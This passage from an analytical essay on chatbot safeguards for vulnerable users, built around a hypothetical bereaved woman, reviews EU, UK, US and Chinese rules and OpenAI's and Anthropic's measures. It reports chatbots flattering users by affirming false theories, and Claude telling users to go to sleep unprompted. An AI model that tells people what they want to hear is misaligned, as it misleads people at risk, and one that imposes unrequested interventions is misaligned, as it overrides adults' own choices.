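Changes between sessions are harder to test because researchers need the finished product with its memory switched on. Weilnhammer and colleagues used developer APIs, which leave out features such as memory, and Kempermann and colleagues tested single questions. In a test across sessions, one simulated user would describe two sleepless nights and a frightening theory, then return the next day, a month later and six months later to ask for a spreadsheet formula. A second user would ask only for the formulas. If the chatbot still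 answers the first user differently from the second after six months, its earlier assessment of the first user is still affecting its answers.

The opposite test would check whether a chatbot misses a problem because it forgets earlier conversations. A simulated user would hold 26 weekly conversations, mentioning friends less and less and staying up later and later. People who read all 26 should be worried, but no single conversation should seem wrong on its own. Testers could then see whether the chatbot responds to the pattern, and how much it has to remember to do so.

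All these tests depend on simulated users changing the way real people do. A language model told to play a sleepless woman will probably mention that she is tired, whereas the real Carol may say only that everything finally makes sense. *SimAI* (2026) describes simulated patients built on psychological network models, in which one symptom can set off another. That might make a decline more believable than a sudden switch between two sets of instructions. Mental health professionals found these patients realistic, but that does not show that the simulation's processes match those in real patients. Conversations donated by people who later describe when they stopped sleeping would be a better source for the scripts.

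## Do laws protect groups or states?

A company can revise its tests every month, but legislators have to specify in advance whom a rule protects and what triggers it. Carol's worst night in April is a useful case for checking the wording of such rules. She is forty-six, has no diagnosis, is grieving for her brother, and is awake at three in the morning.

### Europe's vulnerable consumer

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive selling. Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Article 5(3) sets a more protective test for practices likely to distort the choices only of a clearly identifiable group. Courts then judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group, provided that its members are particularly vulnerable because of "mental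 or physical infirmity, age or credulity" and the trader could have foreseen this.

Carol would struggle to qualify. Ordinary grief is not an infirmity, and people awake at three in the morning would be hard to call a clearly identifiable group. Her lawyer might argue that lost sleep had made her credulous. He could also cite 2021 guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The guidance accepts that vulnerability can depend on context, but it does not bind the courts.

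Article 9, on aggressive selling, comes closer to her case. Courts can consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A chatbot company that knew of the death and used it to sell Carol a more expensive subscription in the middle of the night could break this rule. But the directive covers only commercial practices, so it would rarely apply to the main danger in her case, a chatbot that helps her build a theory about her brother's last messages.

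In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal moves misfortune into the definition of vulnerability. Alongside disability, age and credulity, the new wording includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement fits that description well, and the vulnerability would presumably end when the person's judgment recovered. A sleepless night not caused by misfortune might not be grave enough.

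Other parts of the proposal would do less for her. Article 13 would ban some personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, but only if the trader knows with "reasonable certainty" that the buyer is one of them. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out, so a company that never asks is unlikely to break the ban. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also points out that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but that the article on advertising omits it. That article would protect minors and stop companies from using sensitive data, such as health records, to target anyone, but Carol's bereavement is probably not health data.

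At the end of November, William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) still described the act as a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems, including chatbots, that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers only systems that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In guidelines published the same month, the Commission counted some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt. But it excluded loneliness, reasoning that anyone may experience it, so it is not a specific social or economic situation. Bereavement presumably falls outside the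 ban for the same reason.

On the state view, by contrast, the fact that anyone can become lonely is a reason to protect everyone. The Commission replies that these cases may be covered by a neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(a), which bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the victim is. Carol could rely on that rule only if she showed that the chatbot used such a technique, and a habit of agreeing with users may not be one.

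### Vulnerable by design

Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, and colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2021 and 2022. They observed that online traders track people, learn what each person responds to and adapt their pages accordingly. Traders who can do this can find or create a weak moment in almost anybody, so they do not need to look for a weak group. Helberger and colleagues therefore treat *digital vulnerability* as a universal condition that arises from the design of digital markets and from how much more traders know than their customers.

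Their theory allows for passing states. Like Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, they distinguish between a standing exposure that everyone shares and the moments when a particular person is actually open to exploitation. But the law would regulate design, without having to detect those moments. Traders would have to show that their personalised practices were fair, instead of consumers having to prove them unfair.

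This describes some of Carol's situation well. She confided in the chatbot about her loss, and its answers adapt to her every night. But Helberger and colleagues were mainly concerned with traders who profit from a customer's decision. The chatbot's maker may gain nothing from Carol's theory except another night of use, and the chatbot might agree with her even if its maker gained nothing at all.

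A ban on manipulative design can rest on the manipulation alone, without any claim that consumers are vulnerable. That claim matters more for the burden of proof. If consumers in general cannot see how a trader is influencing them, it is unreasonable to expect them to prove that influence in court.

The Digital Fairness Act would adopt part of this approach. Its Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business, and would blacklist certain designs. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* notes that the proposal also tackles addictive features such as autoplay and persistent notifications. These rules would protect everyone by default, so Carol would benefit without having to prove anything about herself. However, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and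 colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal can protect people well where AI agents are involved.

The proposal still defines a vulnerable consumer separately, and regulators have defended keeping both ideas. In *Public consultation*, a response on EU consumer policy, the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority accepts that all consumers may be vulnerable from time to time, but adds that children and the elderly may need targeted protection.

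### When half the country is vulnerable

Carol is vulnerable under the guidance of the FCA, the British financial regulator, which groups the causes of vulnerability under four headings: health, life events, resilience and capability. Bereavement is a life event, as are losing a job and separating from a partner. The guidance applies when Carol calls her bank about her brother's account, but not when she talks to ChatGPT.

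The definition covers many people. In the FCA's Financial Lives survey, 46% of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020. The share had risen to 53% by October, after the pandemic had begun, and was still about half in 2024.

The rise in 2020 is good evidence that much of what the FCA measures can change quickly. Lost jobs and falling incomes could have added seven percentage points in eight months, but ageing and lasting disability are too slow to have done so. More people must have become vulnerable than the net rise, because others will have recovered in the same months.

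The FCA uses this definition to tell firms how to run their business; it is too broad to identify which customers should get priority. Firms should find out which needs are common among their customers, design products for those needs, make it easy for people to disclose a difficulty, and train staff to notice one. For example, a bank might let a widow report a death once rather than to every department. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty rules have also required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to check whether some groups of customers get worse results than others.

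That check could easily miss the people in most trouble. Suppose 2% of a bank's customers are in crisis and 20% of those suffer a serious loss, compared with 1% of everyone else. If the bank compares the vulnerable half of its customers with the other half, it will find loss rates of about 1.8% and 1%. The difference looks modest because the customers in crisis make up only 4% of the vulnerable half. To protect them, a regulator would have to ask for results by type and severity of need.

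### Three laws on companion chatbots

California, New York and China have written rules specifically for companion chatbots. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) sets out New York's law, which took effect in November 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the *Interim Measures* (2026) gives their full text.

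These laws can protect Carol only if she is using a product they cover. New York's law covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. China excludes work assistants and question-answering services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. California's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to bots that people use solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

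A general chatbot that helps with spreadsheet formulas during the day and talks with a user about a dead brother at night doesn't fit neatly into any of these definitions. California's law probably covers it, since it can meet a user's social needs, but its maker could reasonably argue that New York's does not. Carol used the same product in January and April, so a rule that classifies a product only once can miss a change in how someone uses it, much as a list of vulnerable people can miss a change in the person.

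The table separates the main duties by what triggers them.

| Trigger | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's age | For known minors: a notice that they are talking to AI, and measures against sexual content | None | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, parental consent for other services under 14, a minors' mode, and extra guidance and warnings for the elderly |
| What the user says or does | Referral to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect such expressions, and a referral | Calming replies to extreme emotion, intervention and a call to an emergency contact in grave danger, and reminders on signs of dependence |
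| Length of use | For known minors: a reminder every three hours to take a break | A notice every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | A reminder of the time after every two hours of continuous use |
| None (the duty covers every user) | A notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | A notice at the start, at most once a day | A ban on designing a service to replace social contact or create dependence |

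Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules puts it in a separate sentence that applies to everyone.

Suppose Carol uses a companion app that all three laws cover, and talks to it from one until four in the morning. In California, the company owes her little that night, because she is an adult, has not mentioned suicide, and knows she is talking to a machine. New York's law requires the app to tell her at one and again at four that she is talking to a machine, which she already knows. In China, the app has to show her a time reminder at three.

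Only China's measures might also require a response to what she writes. Under Article 13, a company that notices extreme emotion must try to calm the user and encourage her to seek help. A woman who has not slept for two nights and has never felt so clear-headed could well meet that description, although a company might read her message as good news. If she were in obvious danger of suicide or facing a major financial loss, the company would have to intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. It would already have a contact's name, because the measures require companies to ask for one at registration, when most users are presumably well.

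California's legislators first considered reminding all users every three hours that the chatbot is not human, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The final law limits this reminder to known minors, a group defined by age. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, shows that the bill had also addressed rewards delivered at unpredictable intervals, which encourage people to keep using a product, but the final law does not mention them. New York may also add rules based on age. A bill to ban companion features that are unsafe for minors has advanced to a third reading in the State Senate.

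From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This figure will be a count of referrals, not people, so it will be as hard to interpret as the companies' own counts of conversations. The law also limits what the reports may contain, and the number of people referred is not among the permitted items.

### The Chinese debate about groups

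Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, argue in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* that China's measures rely too heavily on age. They object that the measures sort users into minors, adults and the elderly, and give no special protection to people with disabilities or fragile mental health. They point out that under China's Civil Code, whether someone can make binding decisions depends on mental condition as well as age.

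Dong and Wang's criticism is fair for the special protections, but Article 13 already covers people of any age who are in distress. Their first proposed remedy is to add another group, users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems, which would not include Carol. A company would need the consent of a named contact before offering emotional companionship to anyone in this group. Dong and Wang insist that the contact should not be a barrier to access, but a contact who refused consent would block it.

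Their other proposal treats vulnerability as a state. Because mental states fluctuate, they argue, a single assessment is not enough. Companies would assess users before giving them access to features such as immersive role-play, much as banks check whether an investment suits a customer, and would repeat the assessment when someone's behaviour changed markedly. Users could challenge the result and ask for a human review. This could identify Carol as vulnerable in April, provided the company knew how she behaved in January.

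Xin (2026) argues in *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* that American laws leave adults to manage their own relationships with chatbots and step in only at extremes such as suicide, whereas China's draft measures treated users as vulnerable more generally. The final texts mostly support this contrast, though New York's repeated notices also go to people who are in no trouble.

The penalties vary as much as the duties. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. China's regulators can fine a company up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health, a sum New York's penalty could reach in two days. But Chinese regulators can also order the company to stop the service, which could cost it far more.

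### Replika: a case about children that affected adults

In February 2023, before any of these laws existed, Italy used data protection law against the companion chatbot Replika. The Italian authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the chatbot had no way to check users' ages and gave replies unsuitable for children.

The Garante also mentioned the risk to people in a state of emotional fragility, which could describe almost any adult at a bad time. But its legal case depended mainly on the use of personal data and on children, who cannot validly agree to such a contract under Italian law. In 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros. The breaches were again no proper legal basis for using personal data, an inadequate privacy notice and no age checks. None of them required the Garante to show that any particular user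 had been fragile.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues later studied how adults reacted when Luka ended erotic conversation for everyone. They found signs of mourning in posts on a Reddit forum for Replika users, as if people had lost a partner. Luka restored the feature in March 2023 for customers who had joined before February.

Many of these adults may have been in an ordinary state until the update made them vulnerable. A list of vulnerable groups would not have included them, and a detector looking for signs of despair would have found some of them only after the harm had begun. Advance warning and a gradual change might have helped more. China's measures require companies to warn users, where possible, before closing a service and to consider safety during upgrades. They do not expressly require a warning when a service stays open but a user's virtual partner changes character.

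### Why legislators prefer groups

Legislators still have good reasons to write rules about groups. A court can establish a user's date of birth from a document, then check whether the company applied the rules for minors. Establishing how clearly Carol was thinking at three in the morning would be much harder, and she may not remember accurately herself. Group rules also give companies more certainty. They can show a regulator a minors' mode, but it is hard to say when they have looked carefully enough for signs of despair.

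Even a user's age can be uncertain online. California's rules for minors apply only when the company knows a user is one, so companies have an incentive not to find out. China requires effective measures to identify minors, but any such measure will sometimes misclassify an adult as a child.

Groups based on health are harder still to verify. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank, warns that protecting people by categories such as age or health may conflict with the EU's limits on the use of sensitive data. A company that cannot lawfully record a diagnosis cannot apply a special rule to people who have one. Protecting people by state raises the same difficulty, because a note that a user seemed manic on a particular day is also sensitive.

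Alcohol law has long combined both kinds of rule. In England it is an offence to sell alcohol to a child, and also to sell it to anyone who is drunk. Bar staff check a customer's age on an identity card, but they have to judge drunkenness, a passing state, from how the customer speaks and behaves. They often fail to refuse drunk customers. When Karen Hughes and colleagues sent actors pretending to be drunk into bars in an English city, staff served them in more than four out of five attempts.

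That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes companies will follow a duty based on a customer's state without enforcement. But the experiment shows how an inspector could check compliance without knowing any real customer's state of mind. A regulator could test chatbots the same way, using simulated users whose condition it already knows.

### Reasonable detection and response

No law can sensibly require a company to notice every user in trouble. New York's law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and California's requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. The law firm ZwillGen interprets California's wording to mean that simple keyword filters will not be enough. Neither law specifies how many cases a company may miss. A regulator could start by requiring all companies to test their detectors on the same conversations and publish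 the rates of missed cases and false alarms.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the company responds to a flag. The hypothetical detector described earlier wrongly flags about 1,000 of a million users in a week. If the company showed a crisis line number to everyone it flagged, those 1,000 people would see a message they did not need. If it contacted their families, 1,000 families would hear about a crisis that did not exist. China's measures reduce this problem by requiring contact only when the danger is clear. A general standard could likewise require more certainty for more intrusive responses.

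A duty that starts only when someone mentions suicide would not cover Carol. Legislators could instead base the duty on what a careful person would have noticed in the same conversation. A careful person who read that a bereaved woman had not slept for two nights would probably have suggested that she rest before discussing her theory further. Companies would be less certain of what this standard requires, at least until courts had decided some cases, so it would suit mild responses better than calls to relatives.

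The law would also have to specify which conversations a company must consider. If it must consider only the current one, it can truthfully say that Carol's messages on a given night contained nothing alarming, even though her theory had been growing for weeks. If it must consider all of them, it would have to keep reviewing every user's private conversations, including those of users who never become vulnerable.

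## Which safeguards should apply to everyone, to a state or to a group?

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't waited for legislators to decide how much companies must notice about their users. By late 2026, each had introduced defaults for all users, safeguards triggered by a user's state, rules for particular groups, and settings that users can turn on themselves.

### What the companies do

A program called a router chooses which of ChatGPT's models handles a sensitive message. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), sensitive messages from people who had selected a faster model first went to slower reasoning models and later to GPT-5 Instant, which answers sooner. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decides message by message and that each switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Routing is therefore triggered by a user's state, though it treats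 that state as something that may last for only one message.

Break reminders depend on how long someone has been chatting. In OpenAI's example, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can click "Keep chatting".

OpenAI has a group rule for minors, but it often has to guess who is a minor. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system may consider the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. The estimate can change, so an adult who has used the standard version for a year may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens, which tones down violent, sexual and romantic content, among other things. She can get out by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, after which OpenAI stops estimating her age.

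A rule that uses behaviour to identify members of a group may respond to a passing state by accident. In April, Carol's messages move from office hours to the middle of the night, and from invoices to her family. OpenAI doesn't disclose which hours or topics it treats as signs of youth, so outsiders can't tell whether this change would put her in the teenage version. If it did, she would lose access to romantic role-play, which is unrelated to her theory about her brother's last messages.

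Anthropic trains Claude to avoid *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth, and this default applies to everyone. The company's crisis banner is meant to respond to a user's state. A small separate model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and when it finds them, a list of helplines appears. But under Anthropic's written protocol, the banner also appears for people who want to help a friend in distress or who write fiction centred on suicide. Because the trigger is partly the topic of the conversation, a novelist who is not in distress may see the banner as often as someone in danger.

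Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI with minors. It allows only adults to use Claude and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with them. It had earlier announced that it would show a notice to anyone who spends an hour on the service.

Claude's users can also choose to get a reminder after a set amount of time each day, or set *quiet hours* for when they would rather do something else. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* says that neither setting locks anyone out. The table sorts the main measures by what triggers them.

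| Trigger | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None (applies to everyone) | Refusal to give self-harm instructions, and training not to affirm delusions | Training against sycophancy |
| Length of session | Break reminders | Only if the user sets a reminder |
| Signs in the conversation | Routing and safety summaries | Crisis banner |
| A choice made beforehand | Trusted Contact, which also requires signs of self-harm | Break reminders and quiet hours |
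| Age | ChatGPT for Teens and parental controls | Adults only |

In October 2026 OpenAI announced safeguards against violence that apply to everyone, to a state and to a group. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*, the company will limit details of past mass attacks for everyone and let ChatGPT end conversations in which any user seems fixated on violence. It will also withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even when they show no violent intent.

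### What the companies have measured

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced answers that broke the company's guidelines by 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians reviewing answers to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. Much of this improvement came from changing the model that most people use, which protects users without anyone having to detect their state.

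OpenAI also reported that its work on recognising context, which includes its safety summaries, raised the rate of safe answers by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company gave no starting rate, so the rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

Anthropic's results show why long conversations need special attention. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly showed a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of the longer test conversations. In another test, the model continued real conversations that older models had begun. It recovered in 91% of those about suicide and other mental health struggles, but in only 10% of those that tested for sycophancy. The 10% figure is worrying for someone like Carol, who needs the chatbot to stop agreeing with her after weeks of agreement.

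All these figures measure the chatbot's answers. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis about what they did next. About 60% said they had taken a constructive step: 22% had used a coping technique that the chatbot suggested, 20% had sought professional care and 18% had talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. The survey had no comparison group and relied on volunteers' memories of one conversation each, with which most were satisfied, but it still gives reason to doubt that providing a helpline number is enough.

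### A rule for choosing between everyone and a state

A company considering a new safeguard, such as a message that interrupts the conversation to suggest rest, has to weigh its benefit to vulnerable users against the nuisance to everyone else. Let $p$ be the share of conversations in which the user is vulnerable, $b$ the average benefit of the safeguard in one of them, and $c$ the nuisance in any other conversation. A detector flags a share $s$ of the conversations with vulnerable users, its sensitivity, and a share $f$ of the others, its false-alarm rate.

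$$\text{Net benefit of a universal default} = pb - (1-p)c$$

$$\text{Net benefit of a state-triggered safeguard} = spb - f(1-p)c$$

The universal default is better when

$$(1-s)\,p\,b > (1-f)(1-p)\,c$$

The left side is the benefit to vulnerable people the detector would miss, and the right side is the burden on people it would correctly leave alone.

Suppose $p$ is 1/300, Anthropic's share for severe vulnerability, and the detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 300,000 conversations, 1,000 involve a vulnerable user. The detector catches 700 of them and wrongly flags 2,990 other conversations. Interrupting every conversation would reach the remaining 300 vulnerable users but also interrupt 296,010 more conversations unnecessarily. That is about 987 unnecessary interruptions for each additional vulnerable user reached, so interrupting everyone is better only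 if $b$ is more than about 987 times $c$.

The state-triggered version has a much lower threshold. It beats having no safeguard when $spb$ exceeds $f(1-p)c$, which here means that $b$ is more than about 4.3 times $c$. When $b$ is between 4.3 and 987 times $c$, the company should use the detector.

Preventing a death is worth more than 987 dismissed pop-ups, but $b$ is the average benefit over all vulnerable conversations. If an interruption changes the outcome in only one vulnerable conversation in 1,000, avoiding the bad outcome must be worth at least 987,000 unnecessary interruptions. It may well be worth that many, but the company needs evidence that interruptions improve any outcomes.

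The threshold depends more on what counts as vulnerable than on the quality of the detector. Even if the detector caught only 10% of vulnerable conversations, $b$ would have to be more than about 329 times $c$ to justify the universal default. Including moderate vulnerability raises $p$ to about 2% and lowers the threshold from 987 to about 162. The benefit per conversation would presumably be lower too, because people in moderate trouble have less to lose.

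The rule also assumes that the safeguard works equally well in both versions. People who see a reminder every day may have stopped reading it by the time they need it, which is another reason to save interruptions for detected states.

### What should apply to everyone

Universal defaults make sense when they do almost no harm to ordinary users. The best example is a safeguard against endorsing false beliefs. A user with a mistaken theory about tax law is better off hearing that it is wrong, even if he is rested and content. In such cases $c$ is negative, so under the rule the safeguard should apply to everyone, however good the detector is. Carol would benefit too, whether or not a detector flagged her claim that she has never felt so clear.

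However, training a model to disagree more often can make its pushback feel excessive to users, as Anthropic found with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained that model to push back more, and it recovered in 37% of the sycophancy tests, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic had reduced the tendency. A sensible default is to correct false claims for all users without treating every opinion as something to correct.

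Refusing to give self-harm instructions also has little effect on other users, provided the model can tell requests for them from harmless requests. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as research into suicide prevention. Safety summaries also seem to do little harm to ordinary chats. In OpenAI's internal tests, people showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, though these tests can't measure how people feel about a company keeping notes on them.

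Interruptions, helpline banners and suggestions to stop chatting burden users who don't need them, so companies should use them only when they detect a vulnerable state. A mistaken message to a relative does far more harm. Human review of Trusted Contact notifications reduces that harm. If reviewers removed 90% of the false alarms and kept all the true ones, the benefit of a correct notification would need to be only about 0.43 times the harm of a wrong one, instead of 4.3 times, for notifications to do more good than harm. But review takes time, and even an hour is a long wait for somebody in immediate danger.

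The rule also works for groups, because group membership is a crude detector of vulnerability. Applying a safeguard to the 5% segment from earlier, whose members are vulnerable ten times as often as everybody else, would cover about 34% of vulnerable conversations and 5% of the others. The detector in the example covers twice as many vulnerable conversations with a fifth of the false alarms, so it is better however large the safeguard's benefits and drawbacks are.

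A detector's sensitivity would be close to zero for dangers that nothing in the conversation reveals, such as the false idea of relationships that children may form. In that case, a group rule may be the only way to protect children short of restricting everyone.

### Is three in the morning a fair signal?

The time of day would be a poor trigger for a safeguard on its own, even though it is easy to record and the risk of suicide per waking person is several times higher at three in the morning than over the whole day. If, say, 20% of severely vulnerable conversations happen at night, compared with 10% of other conversations, a safeguard that switched on every night would miss 80% of the vulnerable ones. To be better than no safeguard, it would also have to do about 150 times as much good in each vulnerable conversation as it does harm in each of the others.

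A safeguard triggered by the time of night would also repeatedly affect the same people by mistake. A detector that misreads a user's joke may never make another mistake with that user, but a night nurse would get a reminder to sleep on every shift. Bakers, security guards and parents of newborns would get repeated reminders too. A company that used the hour to decide who gets a restricted version would disadvantage people for working at night.

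Chatbots can also get the hour wrong. In May 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to go to bed. For one user, this often happened at about 8:30 in the morning. Some found it thoughtful and others annoying. It does not seem to have been a deliberate safeguard, since an Anthropic employee called it a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. A company that wants to base a safeguard on the time of day would at least need to know the user's time zone, which changes when she travels.

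Comparing people with their own habits would be fairer to the nurse, but the chatbot would still misjudge someone who had just started working nights. It could deal with this by asking, "Have you slept?" Answering takes the nurse a few seconds, and the answer is better evidence of whether someone is short of sleep than the time of day is.

A chatbot can also use the time of day to choose what to recommend, without judging who is vulnerable. A clinician whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed pointed out that crises can happen outside therapists' office hours. At three in the morning, a chatbot could suggest a helpline that is open then and help the user plan whom to call after breakfast. This would help Carol without harming the nurse.

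### When should a safeguard switch off?

A vulnerable state can last all night, so routing each message separately protects the person too briefly. If a router flags 70% of messages from a person in trouble and 1% of ordinary messages, three in ten of that person's messages still go to the ordinary model. If each flag kept the more careful model on for the next five messages, fewer than one in 1,000 would go to the ordinary model, assuming the router's errors were independent. About 6% of ordinary messages would then also go to the careful model. In practice the errors would often repeat, because Carol's lucid messages about a false theory might all look harmless.

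Claude's crisis banner is timed differently. Once it has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. This spares the user repeated interruptions, but the user may still be in danger during that time. A company should therefore time the helpline notice and the chatbot's caution separately. The notice can appear once and then stop, while the chatbot keeps answering carefully until there is some evidence of recovery, such as a night's sleep, and not just one calm message.

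Some safeguards may also switch on too late. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on new teenage accounts for up to an hour without triggering an alert to the linked parent accounts. Older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations did trigger alerts. If this result is right, the system is better at detecting teenagers who have been in trouble for weeks than those whose trouble has just begun.

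OpenAI disputes the findings, according to WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety*. The company says the testing does not reflect how its safeguards work in practice and may have taken place before all the parental controls were active. Inactive controls could explain the missing alerts on new accounts. If so, parents who set up the controls on the day they become worried would face the same gap.

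### Choosing on a good day for a bad night

People can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what they want a chatbot to do, but it is hard to predict while calm what they will want when distressed. People in a "cold" state, such as calm or a full stomach, underestimate how much a "hot" state such as fear, hunger or craving will change what they want. People in a hot state also underestimate how differently they will feel once it passes. The economist George Loewenstein called these errors the *hot-cold empathy gap*.

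In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers whose snack would arrive in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungry, 78% of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who chose just after lunch. In 2008 Michael Sayette and colleagues similarly found that smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would want to be paid to put off smoking during a later craving.

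Snacks and cigarettes are very different from grief, but the gap would explain why people leave useful settings off. In January, Carol has no reason to name a trusted contact, and she probably can't imagine wanting a chatbot to argue with her about her brother's messages. In April, she can't imagine that the theory will seem strange to her by October.

Waiting until she needs the setting doesn't solve the problem. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting up Trusted Contact may be hard for someone in a crisis. Similarly, Anthropic's help page advises people to write a *safety plan* when they feel a little steadier. The plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact, and the page links to a free tool that takes about five minutes.

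More people may choose in advance if they are offered help. A *psychiatric advance directive* lets a patient state, while well, which treatment she would accept or refuse in a later crisis. In a randomised trial that Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues reported in 2006, 61% of patients offered help with the form completed one, compared with 3% of those given only written information. Chatbot companies could similarly ask every new user to accept or decline a trusted contact, and offer to help them set one up, instead of leaving the option in a settings menu.

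A choice made in advance also has to hold when the user changes her mind. If Carol had set quiet hours in January, starting at midnight, Claude would remind her of them in April, but she could click "Continue" and keep talking about the messages. Parents can set a firmer limit for teenagers by making ChatGPT unavailable at certain hours. TalkLife's *Can I take a break from the app?* describes a firm version for adults. A user of this online support community can press a break button that pauses her own activity there for eight hours.

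A firm lock could harm Carol if the chatbot was her only company that night. Because of the empathy gap, she may also have chosen the lock in January without understanding how lonely she could be. British online gambling rules offer a compromise, letting customers lower their deposit limit at once but making them wait 24 hours to raise it. Similarly, Carol could add protection at any moment, but removing it would take effect the next day. Even then, helplines and emergency information should stay available during the quiet hours.

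### The right to decide while grieving

Some adults object to safeguards they never chose. When OpenAI began routing users to other models, paying customers complained that it did so without clear notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who objected to "silent overrides" and wanted adults to choose a model to suit their own tolerance for risk. Users could not turn routing off at the time. The objection is also serious for people in passing states. A bereaved woman can still sell her house or end a marriage, and it would be odd if talking to a chatbot required more permission than those decisions do.

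English law also treats the ability to make decisions as something that can come and go. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, others must assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless there is evidence that she can't, and an unwise decision is not enough to prove it. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Grief and tiredness alone would rarely remove that ability.

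In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considered a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thought, others should warn the man and let him decide. He made exceptions for a child, someone delirious, and someone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly. His exceptions therefore cover both a group, children, and states that pass.

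Mill's exceptions might cover Carol after two nights without sleep, but a chatbot can't examine her, and it will be wrong about many others who write similar things. That is a reason to warn users rather than compel them. The chatbot can tell Carol that lost sleep distorts judgment and suggest leaving her theory until morning, without ending the conversation or calling anyone.

Declining to endorse the theory is not paternalism, because it leaves her as free as before. Her right to reach her own conclusions doesn't include a right to have a chatbot agree with them. Routing is harder to justify when it is invisible, because users can't object to something they don't notice. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but someone who doesn't know the model has changed won't think to ask. A visible label would address much of this problem.

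Ending conversations about violence needs a separate justification. OpenAI can defend it as protecting other people, which Mill accepted as a reason to restrict liberty. That defence would not justify ending a conversation with a grieving woman who threatens nobody.

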